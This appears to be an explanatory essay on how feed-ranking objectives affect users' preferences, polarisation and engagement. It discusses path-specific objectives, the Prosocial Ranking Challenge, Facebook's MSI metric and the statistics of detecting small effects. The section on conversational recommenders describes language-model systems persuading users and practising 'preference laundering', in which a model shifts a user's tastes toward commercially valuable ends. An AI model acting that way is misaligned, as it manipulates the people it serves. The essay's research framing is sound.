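A path-specific objective gives the system no credit for engagement that it gains by changing its users' preferences. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt designed it for what they call "delicate" parts of the world, such as political beliefs. These are easy to manipulate, and it is hard to say what outcome would be good. A system's designers don't need to define the right beliefs if the system gains nothing by influencing them.

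During training, the designers calculate what the system's choices would have earned if the user's preferences had followed a default course. In the worked example, the steering feed gets 14 interactions in each later session only because the user's interest has risen to 0.8. If the same posts would have earned 8 at an interest of 0.5, the steering feed is credited with 80 interactions over ten sessions, compared with 100 for leaving the user alone. Steering therefore scores lower without the designers having to choose the size of a penalty.

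The designers must still choose the default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three options: simulating what would happen under a trusted system, using a rule for how preferences usually develop, or holding preferences fixed. If preferences are fixed permanently, the feed will keep serving someone's old interests after those interests have changed, a problem that Kasirzadeh and Evans also raise. If the designers instead update the fixed preferences before each decision, the feed can follow real changes, but it will also follow any shift that it has already caused by accident.

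Farquhar and colleagues tested all three options in the simulated news feed of Krueger and colleagues. Each slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningful harm to accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. None stopped the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a completely random recommender changed them. The method therefore makes users safe only if their preferences are "stable", meaning that influence is unlikely to do harm when the system has no incentive to exert it. Ordinary experiments also can't measure the required effects over more than one step, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

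### Does manipulation require intent?

The two remedies correspond to different views of what makes influence manipulative. Farquhar and colleagues say a system intentionally influences something if it has an incentive to do so and does it. This definition can apply to a ranking formula, which has no intentions in the human sense. Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly say that a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not change people's preferences.

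By either test, the simple feedback that polarised Davidson and Ye's simulated users would not count as manipulation, because nothing in the system depended on the users changing. Carroll and colleagues' method, which compares outcomes regardless of incentives, would still flag it. Outcomes matter more for protecting users, who are no better off if a feed made them hostile by accident. But incentives are a better guide to what a system will do next, because one that gains from steering users may find a new way to do it after its designers block the old one. A platform would therefore have reason to use both remedies.

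### Recommenders that talk

A conversational recommender suggests films, products or news in a dialogue with the user. Research on recommenders built on language models has moved from giving people facts to persuading them, so that more of them accept the suggestions, according to *Reinforced Strategy Optimization for Conversational Recommender Systems via Network-of-Experts* (2025). If training rewards accepted suggestions, persuasion raises the reward within a single conversation, so a shorter-term objective would no longer hide the incentive to influence the user. Such a system can also write a new argument for each person instead of choosing among existing posts, so a platform would have far more possible responses to predict before it could penalise a shift.

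*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours fitting models to individuals but warns that such models could practise "preference laundering", in which a model gradually shifts a user's tastes in a commercially or politically valuable direction and then appears to serve the user's own wishes. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between manipulation of beliefs, of decisions and of engagement. Manipulation of engagement covers responses that lead people into longer, repeated or unintended use, for example by ending every answer with a teasing question.

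Most tests for manipulation by language models examine what the models write. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure the effects on people, including whether users trust the system more, comply with it and keep behaving differently afterwards. A text classifier might catch clickbait or a manipulative sentence, but it could miss a gradual change in a user over months of polite conversation.

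Language models could also help to detect such changes. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes proposals to summarise a person's past sessions, look for drift in their preferences and ask questions that distinguish passing curiosity from lasting interest. A platform could, for example, tell a user that they read mostly about gardening six months ago and mostly about partisan fights now, and ask whether they welcome the change. The user could take into account how the change happened, which a shift score does not measure. However, the platform may earn more from the new interest, and its wording of the summary and the question could influence the answer.

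## What does a redesigned feed cost platforms and users?

A new objective can lower or raise engagement. Carroll and colleagues' penalty on preference shifts reduced it in simulations, but Meta's survey model for short videos raised it among real users. The effect depends partly on how good the existing feed is. If a company has missed easy improvements, a redesign can help users without reducing engagement.

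### When does an improvement require a sacrifice?

The Pareto frontier is the set of designs in which no aim can improve without another getting worse. Suppose a platform wants people to stay longer and see fewer hostile posts, and can choose among four feeds:

| Feed | Minutes per user per day | Hostile posts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 30 | 10 |
| Mild penalty on hostility | 31 | 8 |
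| Strong penalty on hostility | 29 | 4 |
| Less politics of every kind | 28 | 7 |

Only the two penalties are on the frontier. On both measures, the mild penalty does better than the current feed, and the strong penalty does better than the feed with less politics. Compared with the mild penalty, the strong penalty removes four more hostile posts per 100 but reduces use by two minutes a day.

Moving from the current feed to the strong penalty reduces hostility and cuts time spent by a minute a day, but that comparison alone doesn't show that less hostility always means less time spent. The trade-off would be unavoidable only if the platform were already on the frontier, with no feed like the mild penalty that reduces hostility without reducing time spent.

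Even on the frontier, the first steps away from pure engagement ranking can be cheap. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, a note by an economist who has worked for platforms, models each post's predicted engagement and quality as two bell-curve scores with a correlation of γ. If the platform ranks posts by engagement plus β times quality and shows those at the top, the average post it shows has:

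Engagement = (1 + βγ) / √(1 + 2βγ + β²)

Quality = (γ + β) / √(1 + 2βγ + β²)

On both scales, 0 is the average score of all available posts and 1 is the highest score the platform could reach by ranking for that aim alone. Suppose γ is −0.3, meaning more engaging posts tend to be somewhat worse.

| Weight on quality (β) | Engagement | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −0.21 |
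| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

A weight of 0.1 closes almost a third of the quality gap and reduces engagement by half a percent. A small weight reorders only posts with nearly equal predicted engagement, so engagement falls little. Larger weights push down posts that people would have engaged with much more, and engagement falls quickly. Large platforms already use quality terms, so they may have taken the steps that reduce engagement least.

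How much engagement a platform loses by removing bad posts depends partly on the quality of its classifier. If a classifier gives nearly every post the same score, a penalty based on that score falls on good and bad posts alike. As the classifier improves, its scores spread out, and the platform can remove more bad posts for the same loss of engagement. A trade-off that a company measured with 2020 software may therefore be smaller today.

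Companies may also accept a worse trade-off than they could achieve because they don't want to be seen judging content. Cunningham describes platforms that demote every post with a certain sharing pattern because the pattern is common among hateful or misleading posts. Feeding the pattern into a classifier and demoting posts based on the result would be more efficient. The cruder rule looks more neutral, but it also demotes harmless posts that spread in the same way.

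### Three company tests

Cunningham and colleagues describe two tests in which the early results were misleading. In one, Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer quality terms. The missing penalties on clickbait and on links to "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements, had the largest effect. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users.

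YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have favoured the worse feed in both cases. Users click on a misleading headline immediately but may take months to learn that the feed wastes their time. Neither account gives the size of the eventual difference, so the tests show that an early loss can become a gain for the platform, but not how large that gain is.

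For its third test, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported these results in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a *New York Times* article that drew on an internal summary of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)".

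The engineers then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it. The outcome fits Cunningham's model, in which many small demotions can reduce engagement less than a few large ones. A Facebook spokesman told the newspaper that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

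Roose and colleagues don't report how far visits fell or how long the test lasted. Visits might have recovered, as watch time did on YouTube, but Cunningham's account gives some reason for doubt. He distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait and spam, from "sensitive" content, such as abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. Demoting sensitive content often hurts retention, whereas demoting low-quality content usually helps it because such posts disappoint people.

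Post B, the invented attack on the other party's voters, is sensitive content. A reader who opens it gets the attack the post promised and may come back for more. The evidence that platforms gain back what they lose by penalising clickbait therefore doesn't show that they would if they penalised B.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Cunningham cites an experiment in which filtering out the most toxic 7% of Facebook content reduced the amount people consumed by 20%. He finds this odd and is not convinced that the researchers ruled out a difference in who dropped out of each group. Engagement did not rise after Facebook reduced political content, according to Social Media Today's summary of documents obtained by *The Wall Street Journal*.

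### Five new feeds on three platforms

These company tests measured users' activity but not their attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) reports a large independent experiment that measured both. Researchers changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. The sample was 9,386 people who used at least one of these platforms on a desktop computer.

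Participants installed a browser extension that sent each batch of posts to the researchers' server before the posts appeared. The server could reorder, remove or add posts, but left advertisements in place. The team randomly assigned each person to one of five rankers or to a control group, whose feeds went through the same server unchanged. Each ranker had about 1,400 users and the control group about twice as many. A panel of experts helped choose three of the rankers through a competition, and the team chose the other two, which were based on Google's Perspective software.

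| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Used Perspective to move up posts and comments that showed reasoning, personal experience, shared interests, compassion, respect or curiosity |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted points for insults, threats, fearmongering, stereotyping, moral outrage and similar qualities |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political 20% of posts with posts that defied party stereotypes, such as news that Texas produced more solar energy than California |
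| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political or social issues with others that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed |

In the names of the two Perspective rankers, "bridging" means constructive wording, not approval from opposed groups. Diverse Approval is closer to bridging-based ranking. It used GPT-4o mini to predict how much an average member of each party would value a post, from 1 to 5. A post needed a predicted rating of at least 3 from both parties, and the lower rating became its score. The team did not systematically check these predictions against real people's opinions.

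The invented posts show why subtracting points for toxicity can matter. Suppose B opens with a moving personal story and gives reasons for its attack, so that Perspective rates its constructive qualities at 0.35 on average, compared with 0.30 for post A, the explanation of a housing bill. Uprank Bridging puts B first. The other Perspective ranker uses this formula:

Score = constructive qualities − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

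If post A rates 0.1 for both divisive rhetoric and toxicity, it scores 0.20. If post B rates 0.6 and 0.7, it scores −0.30, so A comes first. The platform's engagement ranking still determined which posts were in the batch, but no longer affected their order. On average, posts moved by about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

### The effect on polarisation

The team surveyed participants when they joined, just before the election and again in January 2025. The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Lower figures are better for polarisation but worse for experience. A dagger marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

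| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes per day) | X (minutes per day) | Reddit (minutes per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
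| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Pooled result | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

The polarisation index combines how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other party with how much more comfortable they are having friends from their own party. All five rankers reduced the index, but only two did so significantly. The differences between the rankers were too small for the team to say which worked best.

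The gap in warmth fell by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40, but this result on its own was significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues compare the fall with two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States, and with the 2.1-degree change that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, although the X figure covers only warmth towards the other party.

The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not improve news knowledge. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

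Testing so many outcomes increases the risk of a chance finding. If ten independent outcomes are each tested at the 5% level and nothing has changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. In *Dependent Variables*, a 2024 planning post, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge promised to "control for multiple comparisons" on the main outcomes. The study's preregistration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), listed ten main outcomes but no such correction, and neither the paper nor its supplement reports one.

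The omission matters because the headline result, the fall in polarisation, would not be statistically significant under the simplest correction for ten outcomes. That correction divides the usual threshold by ten, to 0.005, and the published estimate and standard error imply a p-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The worse reported experience would still be significant.

That correction is strict, especially when outcomes are related, and polarisation was the main target of four of the five rankers. The effects of all five also pointed in the same direction, which supports the result, but it is still tentative evidence of a small effect.

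### Did the platforms lose attention?

The experiment only partly supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that polarisation can be reduced "without Sacrificing Engagement". Participants averaged about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. Relative to those averages, the pooled changes in time spent were about −7% on Facebook, +11% on X and −11% on Reddit. For comparison, Facebook users spent 20% less time when the company gave them a chronological feed in 2020.

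The preregistered main measure of time, the total across all three platforms, fell by 0.19 minutes, or about 2%, which was significant only at the 10% level. The total number of likes, comments and other actions did not change significantly.

The pooled figures for time also seem to describe only two of the five rankers. They almost exactly match the supplement's figures for the two Perspective rankers alone. A simple average of the five rankers' separate results would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The match may come from the statistical method, which compares users with controls who share a start date. The team gave most controls the start date of the Perspective rankers, which began about a month before the others.

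Two of the five rankers significantly increased time on X, which suggests that X's own ranking was not maximising the time these users spent there. Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform is on the frontier between "good for society" and "good for business". They don't know why X differed from Facebook and Reddit. Not every redesign increased time on X, and Diverse Approval reduced it by about 17%.

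The evidence that X could also have reduced polarisation without a trade-off is weaker. Each ranker changed all three platforms at once, so it isn't possible to tell from the surveys which platform's feed affected people's attitudes. Among participants who had not used X before the changes began, polarisation fell by only 0.015 SD, which was not significant. This hints that X contributed to the effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. The extension also could not record phone use, so people who spent less time on Facebook in the browser may have spent more time in the app.

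### Who took part, and who paid for the study?

The team screened more than 250,000 people to find participants. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 were in the final sample, mostly because many people removed it within a week. The January survey was completed by 3,739. In the preregistration, the team had expected about 15,000 participants at the start and at most 12,000 at the end.

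The early departures don't bias the comparison between rankers, because nobody's feed changed during the first two weeks. They do limit whom the results describe, since people willing to keep a research extension for months may be unusually patient or interested. Later departures are a greater risk to the comparison, because people who disliked a ranker might have left, making it look better than it was. The team found that treated and control users completed surveys at nearly the same rate, and that the same characteristics predicted completion equally well in both groups. This makes serious bias less likely, although the groups could still have lost people who differed in ways the team did not measure.

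About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way. Polarisation fell by similar amounts in both parties, so a more balanced sample might not have changed that result much, but it might have shown a larger drop in time spent on the platforms. Total time fell by 0.69 minutes a day among participants who were not Democrats, most of them Republicans, and hardly changed among Democrats, though the difference between these groups was significant only at the 10% level.

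Google Jigsaw, the unit that makes Perspective, helped fund the experiment, including its two Perspective rankers. Jigsaw staff helped build those rankers and co-wrote the paper, which declares no competing interests. One of the two significant results came from a Perspective ranker. Readers may reasonably want an independent repeat, but the results don't look like simple promotion of Jigsaw's product, because the plain Perspective ranker had no significant effect on polarisation, and Add News, which did not use Perspective, did as well as the better Perspective ranker.

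### Who bears the cost?

When users spend less time on a platform that sells advertising, they see fewer ads. If ad views on Facebook fell as much as browser time, which dropped 7%, the average ad price would have to rise by about 7% to keep revenue the same. Advertisers might pay more to appear in a calmer feed. Cunningham lists them among the groups that press platforms to limit sensitive content, along with app stores, regulators, the media and investors. He estimates that platforms often spend around 5% of total costs on moderation, although sensitive content typically changes retention by 0.1% or less. Companies evidently think a cleaner feed is worth paying for even when it does not improve retention.

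It is unknown whether advertisers would pay enough. The planning post for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge included the number of advertisements seen among its outcomes, but the 2026 paper doesn't report that number or estimate revenue.

A redesign takes views from some creators and gives them to others. Challenging Stereotypes and Diverse Approval replaced political posts whether or not they were hostile, so a creator whose post wasn't hostile could lose a place in the feed as easily as one whose post was. On Facebook, the sources that supplied the most top-scoring posts for Challenging Stereotypes included The Hill, Fox News and The Daily Beast, so established publishers stood to gain.

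Facebook's own changes after the 2020 election had a similar effect. Roose and colleagues report in *The New York Times* that the company gave more weight to its internal scores for publishers' quality. This made CNN, NPR and the *Times* itself more visible, and hyper-partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but a Facebook executive, Guy Rosen, said the company had never planned to make it permanent.

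A penalty can also reduce creators' reach because of other people's behaviour. Facebook developed a model to demote "hate bait", posts that attract many hateful comments, but used it only in groups and not on publishers' pages. Two people who knew about the decision said Facebook's policy staff had objected that the model would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed this and argued that the model could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that opponents could reduce a page's reach by filling it with hateful comments.

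Other creators benefit from quality terms. Cunningham argues that Facebook drove away people who made original material by letting copies of it spread, and that many of them posted on Instagram, YouTube or TikTok instead. Demoting copies returns views to the people who made the originals. But most creators are unpaid, and attention is a large part of their reward. A fall in likes and comments could discourage them even if readers stayed just as long.

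Users in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had a slightly worse experience. In a survey, they reported whether they had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. Their answers worsened mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Answers worsened by 0.05 SD among Democrats and did not change significantly among other participants.

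Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation about as much as Add News, without a significant decline in users' experience. If those estimates are right, a platform would have little reason to accept the worse experience that came with Add News.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, suggests two reasons for the decline. The team had little chance to test the rankers with users and improve them, and seeing more news about the other side may be unpleasant. But people using the redesigned Bluesky feed that Brady and colleagues tested enjoyed the platform more after the election than those using the engagement feed. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building open-source feeds for Bluesky and related apps. Users will be able to choose and leave these feeds, which will give a better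 idea of what people are willing to give up for a less hostile feed.

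## Why is success so hard to measure?

In 2018, Facebook tried a new objective on a far larger scale than any independent experiment. It wanted people to have more meaningful contact with friends and family, and chose a metric to represent this. The metric rose, but Facebook's own staff came to doubt that the feed had improved.

### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. Facebook's measure was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018) said the feed would become "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

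Falling engagement also motivated the company. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report based on internal documents, found that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

Employees had little more than a month to decide what counted as meaningful, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same documents. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments. They then settled on a points system:

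| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had about five different words. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

The surveys supported these multipliers, because people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. They gave less support to the points for reshares, because many users placed little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as contact between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Five words of sympathy earned the same points as five words of abuse, and Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society noted that the document mentioned no questions about what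 the posts or comments contained.

In the invented example, post A, on the housing bill, has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B, the attack on voters, has a 6% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. If every reply is long enough to count, A scores 0.40 and B scores 1.26. If A's interactions were all between friends and counted in full, while B's were all between strangers, B's score would fall to 0.38, slightly below A's. The multipliers could therefore limit arguments between strangers but not between friends.

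The change worked by its own measure, slowing the fall in comments and mostly increasing the number of daily users. But in Facebook's repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. An internal analysis that November found that links to BuzzFeed and other publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

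Political parties described the same pressure. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

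These accounts come from organisations with an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own negative campaign. Outside research partly supports these accounts. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) finds that the 2018 change filtered out many non-political posts from pages that drew little engagement, while political posts probably survived because they start discussions. Another study, covered in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, found a shift in favour of local Republican parties' pages in late 2018 but could not establish the cause.

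Facebook defended the change in a 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. It said research on well-being had heavily influenced the decision, and conceded that users had become more likely to see posts from relatives and old classmates with extreme views. It also argued that polarisation in the United States began decades before social media, and has fallen in some countries where social media is popular. Clegg (2021) publicly denied in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that the company ignored inconvenient research, and said some proposed fixes had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. These are reasonable answers to the charge that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but they don't address the narrower complaint that the points system rewarded publishers and parties for being hostile.

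### How Facebook revised the measure

In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the role of "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions) in its formula for ranking posts about civic and health topics. This part of the formula had moved a post up if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on fixes, proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but made the launch depend on the same metric the change was meant to correct, saying, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

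Facebook took years to correct the weight on the "angry" reaction. In the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report that it fell from five points in 2017 to four in 2018, then to one and a half and finally to zero in 2020. Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to show dislike with this button, but under the formula, using it led to them seeing more of the same. By 2019 the company's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic political posts.

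After the weight on the "angry" reaction fell to zero, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity did not change. Activity may have held steady partly because the reaction was rare. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions earned only about 3% as many points as likes.

Facebook also found that its scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion. Facebook usually penalised a harmful post by halving its score, which would have left a post that scored a billion at the top.

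Facebook's objective has since moved away from its 2018 aim. Stepanov and Gupta report that by April 2023 Facebook was relying less on engagement and more on surveys to rank political posts. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, found that news became less visible over those years. In September 2025 Meta said in *Our approach to political content* that it would start treating political posts more like other posts. In November 2025 a US court found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook viewing friends' content, according to SpaceDaily.

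The best protection against Goodhart's law is probably a second measure that affects neither the ranking nor anyone's performance targets, such as a survey of randomly chosen readers. A company would also need to decide in advance how much the second measure must worsen before it cancels a change. Facebook had the surveys and the data on misinformation, but in 2020 it still based its final decisions on MSI.

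### Does less hostility protect democracy?

Most of the experiments on feeds measure affective polarisation, which many researchers care about because they think it weakens democracy. Stray and colleagues cite work linking it to intolerance, political violence and weaker support for democratic norms, but acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence for the last two links.

*How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, 2021) used survey data from Donald Trump's first term. Republicans who were more hostile to the other party supported limits on presidential power less, while more hostile Democrats supported them more. The researchers conclude that polarised people use democratic rules for partisan advantage, defending them when their own side is out of power. However, a survey can't show whether the hostility caused these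 views.

In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) tested whether feelings about a party affect other political views. Participants played a game about trust and money with a partner from one of the parties. The partner's generosity or selfishness changed how participants felt about that party, but did not detectably change their support for democratic norms, their willingness to hold their own party's politicians to account or their views on bipartisanship. If warmer feelings don't affect these views, a feed could reduce polarisation without protecting democracy.

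A few rounds of a game may change a thermometer rating without undoing distrust built up over years, so the experiment doesn't rule out a slower effect. But the 32,059-person study by Voelkel and colleagues also suggests that animosity and support for undemocratic practices are partly separate problems. Stories about likeable people from the other party were among the best ways to reduce animosity, while correcting false beliefs about what the other side wants was among the best ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices.

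It's also unclear whom people have in mind when they rate a party. *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization?* (Druckman and Levendusky, 2019) found that they tend to think of politicians, whom they like less than the party's ordinary voters. A feed with fewer posts like B, which attacks voters, could therefore make readers warmer towards those voters without much changing how they rate the party.

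Researchers can avoid this proxy by measuring democratic attitudes directly, but this is difficult when an attitude is rare, because careless answers can outnumber sincere ones. Suppose 3% of people support partisan violence, and one respondent in ten answers yes or no at random. The survey would show 7.7% support. If a new feed reduced true support by a third, to 2%, the measured figure would fall only to 6.8%. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) found that inattentive answers inflate estimates of Americans' support for political violence. Attention checks and detailed descriptions of specific acts reduce this error.

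### Why well-being surveys seldom move

In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare those who had the MSI feed with a group it had held back from the change for six months. It found no difference in general well-being, although well-being was one of the stated reasons for the change. Cunningham and colleagues report that another test increased the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. They say that even large changes to ranking usually move broad outcomes by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months.

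One explanation is that a feed is a small part of life. Someone's answer to a survey question about life satisfaction also depends on health, work, money and family, so the effect of a slightly calmer half hour on Facebook is hard to detect.

Averages can also hide large effects on a small share of users. If a change improves well-being by 0.3 SD for a tenth of users and does nothing for the rest, the average rises by only 0.03 SD. At the workshop Cunningham and colleagues describe, platforms had often seen effects differ by country, age and level of use, although other participants thought such differences were rare. Researchers can look for effects in groups they have reason to worry about, but they should choose those groups beforehand to limit chance findings.

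Narrow survey questions are more sensitive than broad ones. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but that raising their general well-being was quite difficult. Meta's regular survey asks people whether they have experienced specific problems, such as bullying, in the past seven days. These questions also catch harm that a classifier misses. But a narrow measure can improve without anyone's life getting noticeably better, so platforms still need the broad questions as an occasional check.

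### How many people does it take to detect a small effect?

Polarisation fell by a pooled 0.027 standard deviations in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. If feelings about the other party have a standard deviation of 22 points on a 100-point scale, that is a change of about 0.6 points.

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and treat a result as significant at the 5% level. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

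n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.03, this gives 15.68 ÷ 0.0009, or about 17,400 people in each group, and an effect half that size would require four times as many.

Researchers can reduce the required sample size by also surveying people before the experiment and subtracting the part of each final answer that the first answer predicts. This multiplies the required number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two answers. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.8.

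| Effect (SD) | People per group, final survey only | People per group, with baseline survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 560 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 2,260 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 6,270 |
| 0.015 | 69,700 | 25,100 |

The last row matters when choosing between two redesigned feeds. If one reduces polarisation by 0.03 SD and the other by 0.015 SD, they differ by 0.015 SD, and an experiment large enough to show that each works may be far too small to show which is better.

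These figures include only people who finish the study. If only 40% complete the final survey, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers need to start with about 15,700 people per group to end up with 6,270. Dropouts can therefore cancel most of the reduction in sample size that the baseline survey made possible.

A small experiment can also overstate an effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.015 SD, but the experiment is only precise enough for estimates above 0.024 SD to be significant. Any significant result in the right direction will then be at least 1.6 times the true effect. A platform that picks the winner of many such tests should expect the measured benefit to shrink when it repeats the test.

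Large platforms can recruit enough people easily and measure behaviour without a survey. Outside researchers can pool several similar feeds into one comparison, survey each person several times, or test stronger changes. Pooling makes it harder to tell which feed worked, and a stronger change may be one no platform would adopt.

### Changing one feed leaves the posts the same

Even a very large experiment usually changes only some people's feeds, so the people who write the posts have little reason to write differently. Clementson, in his November 2026 article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" because what authors learn from it gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. He argues that weak effects in short persuasion experiments can therefore coexist with serious risks.

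An example shows what a small test leaves out. Suppose an author with 10,000 followers can write either posts like A or posts like B. The ordinary feed shows A to 20% of followers and B to 50%, while a redesigned feed also shows A to 20% but B to only 10%.

| Followers on the redesigned feed | People who see A | People who see B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 4,960 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 3,000 |
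| 75% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 1,000 |

In a test on 1% of users, writing B still more than doubles the author's audience. The author has a reason to change only when more than 75% of followers have the new feed. The test could therefore measure how readers respond to seeing fewer posts like B, but not what happens when authors stop writing them.

The 2018 well-being survey has the same weakness. Facebook compared people on the new feed with people on the old one, but both groups read posts from the same publishers and parties. If those publishers and parties had already become more negative, both groups would have been worse off and the comparison would have shown no difference.

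Stray and colleagues expect a redesign to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopts it, partly because creators would have different incentives. This is plausible but untested, and creators might respond in less welcome ways. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) uses a theoretical model to show that ranking purely for users' satisfaction can make creators less willing to post, eventually leaving users with less to enjoy. Paying creators might help. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that pays its most able creators instead of showing their posts to people who don't want them.

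### Do authors respond to rewards?

There is some evidence that people post more of what earns them likes and shares. *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people and found that users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. Other events could explain that pattern, so the team also ran two experiments with 240 people on an imitation of Twitter. Participants chose what to post, and the researchers controlled the likes they received. Those who got more likes for outrage learned to post more of it.

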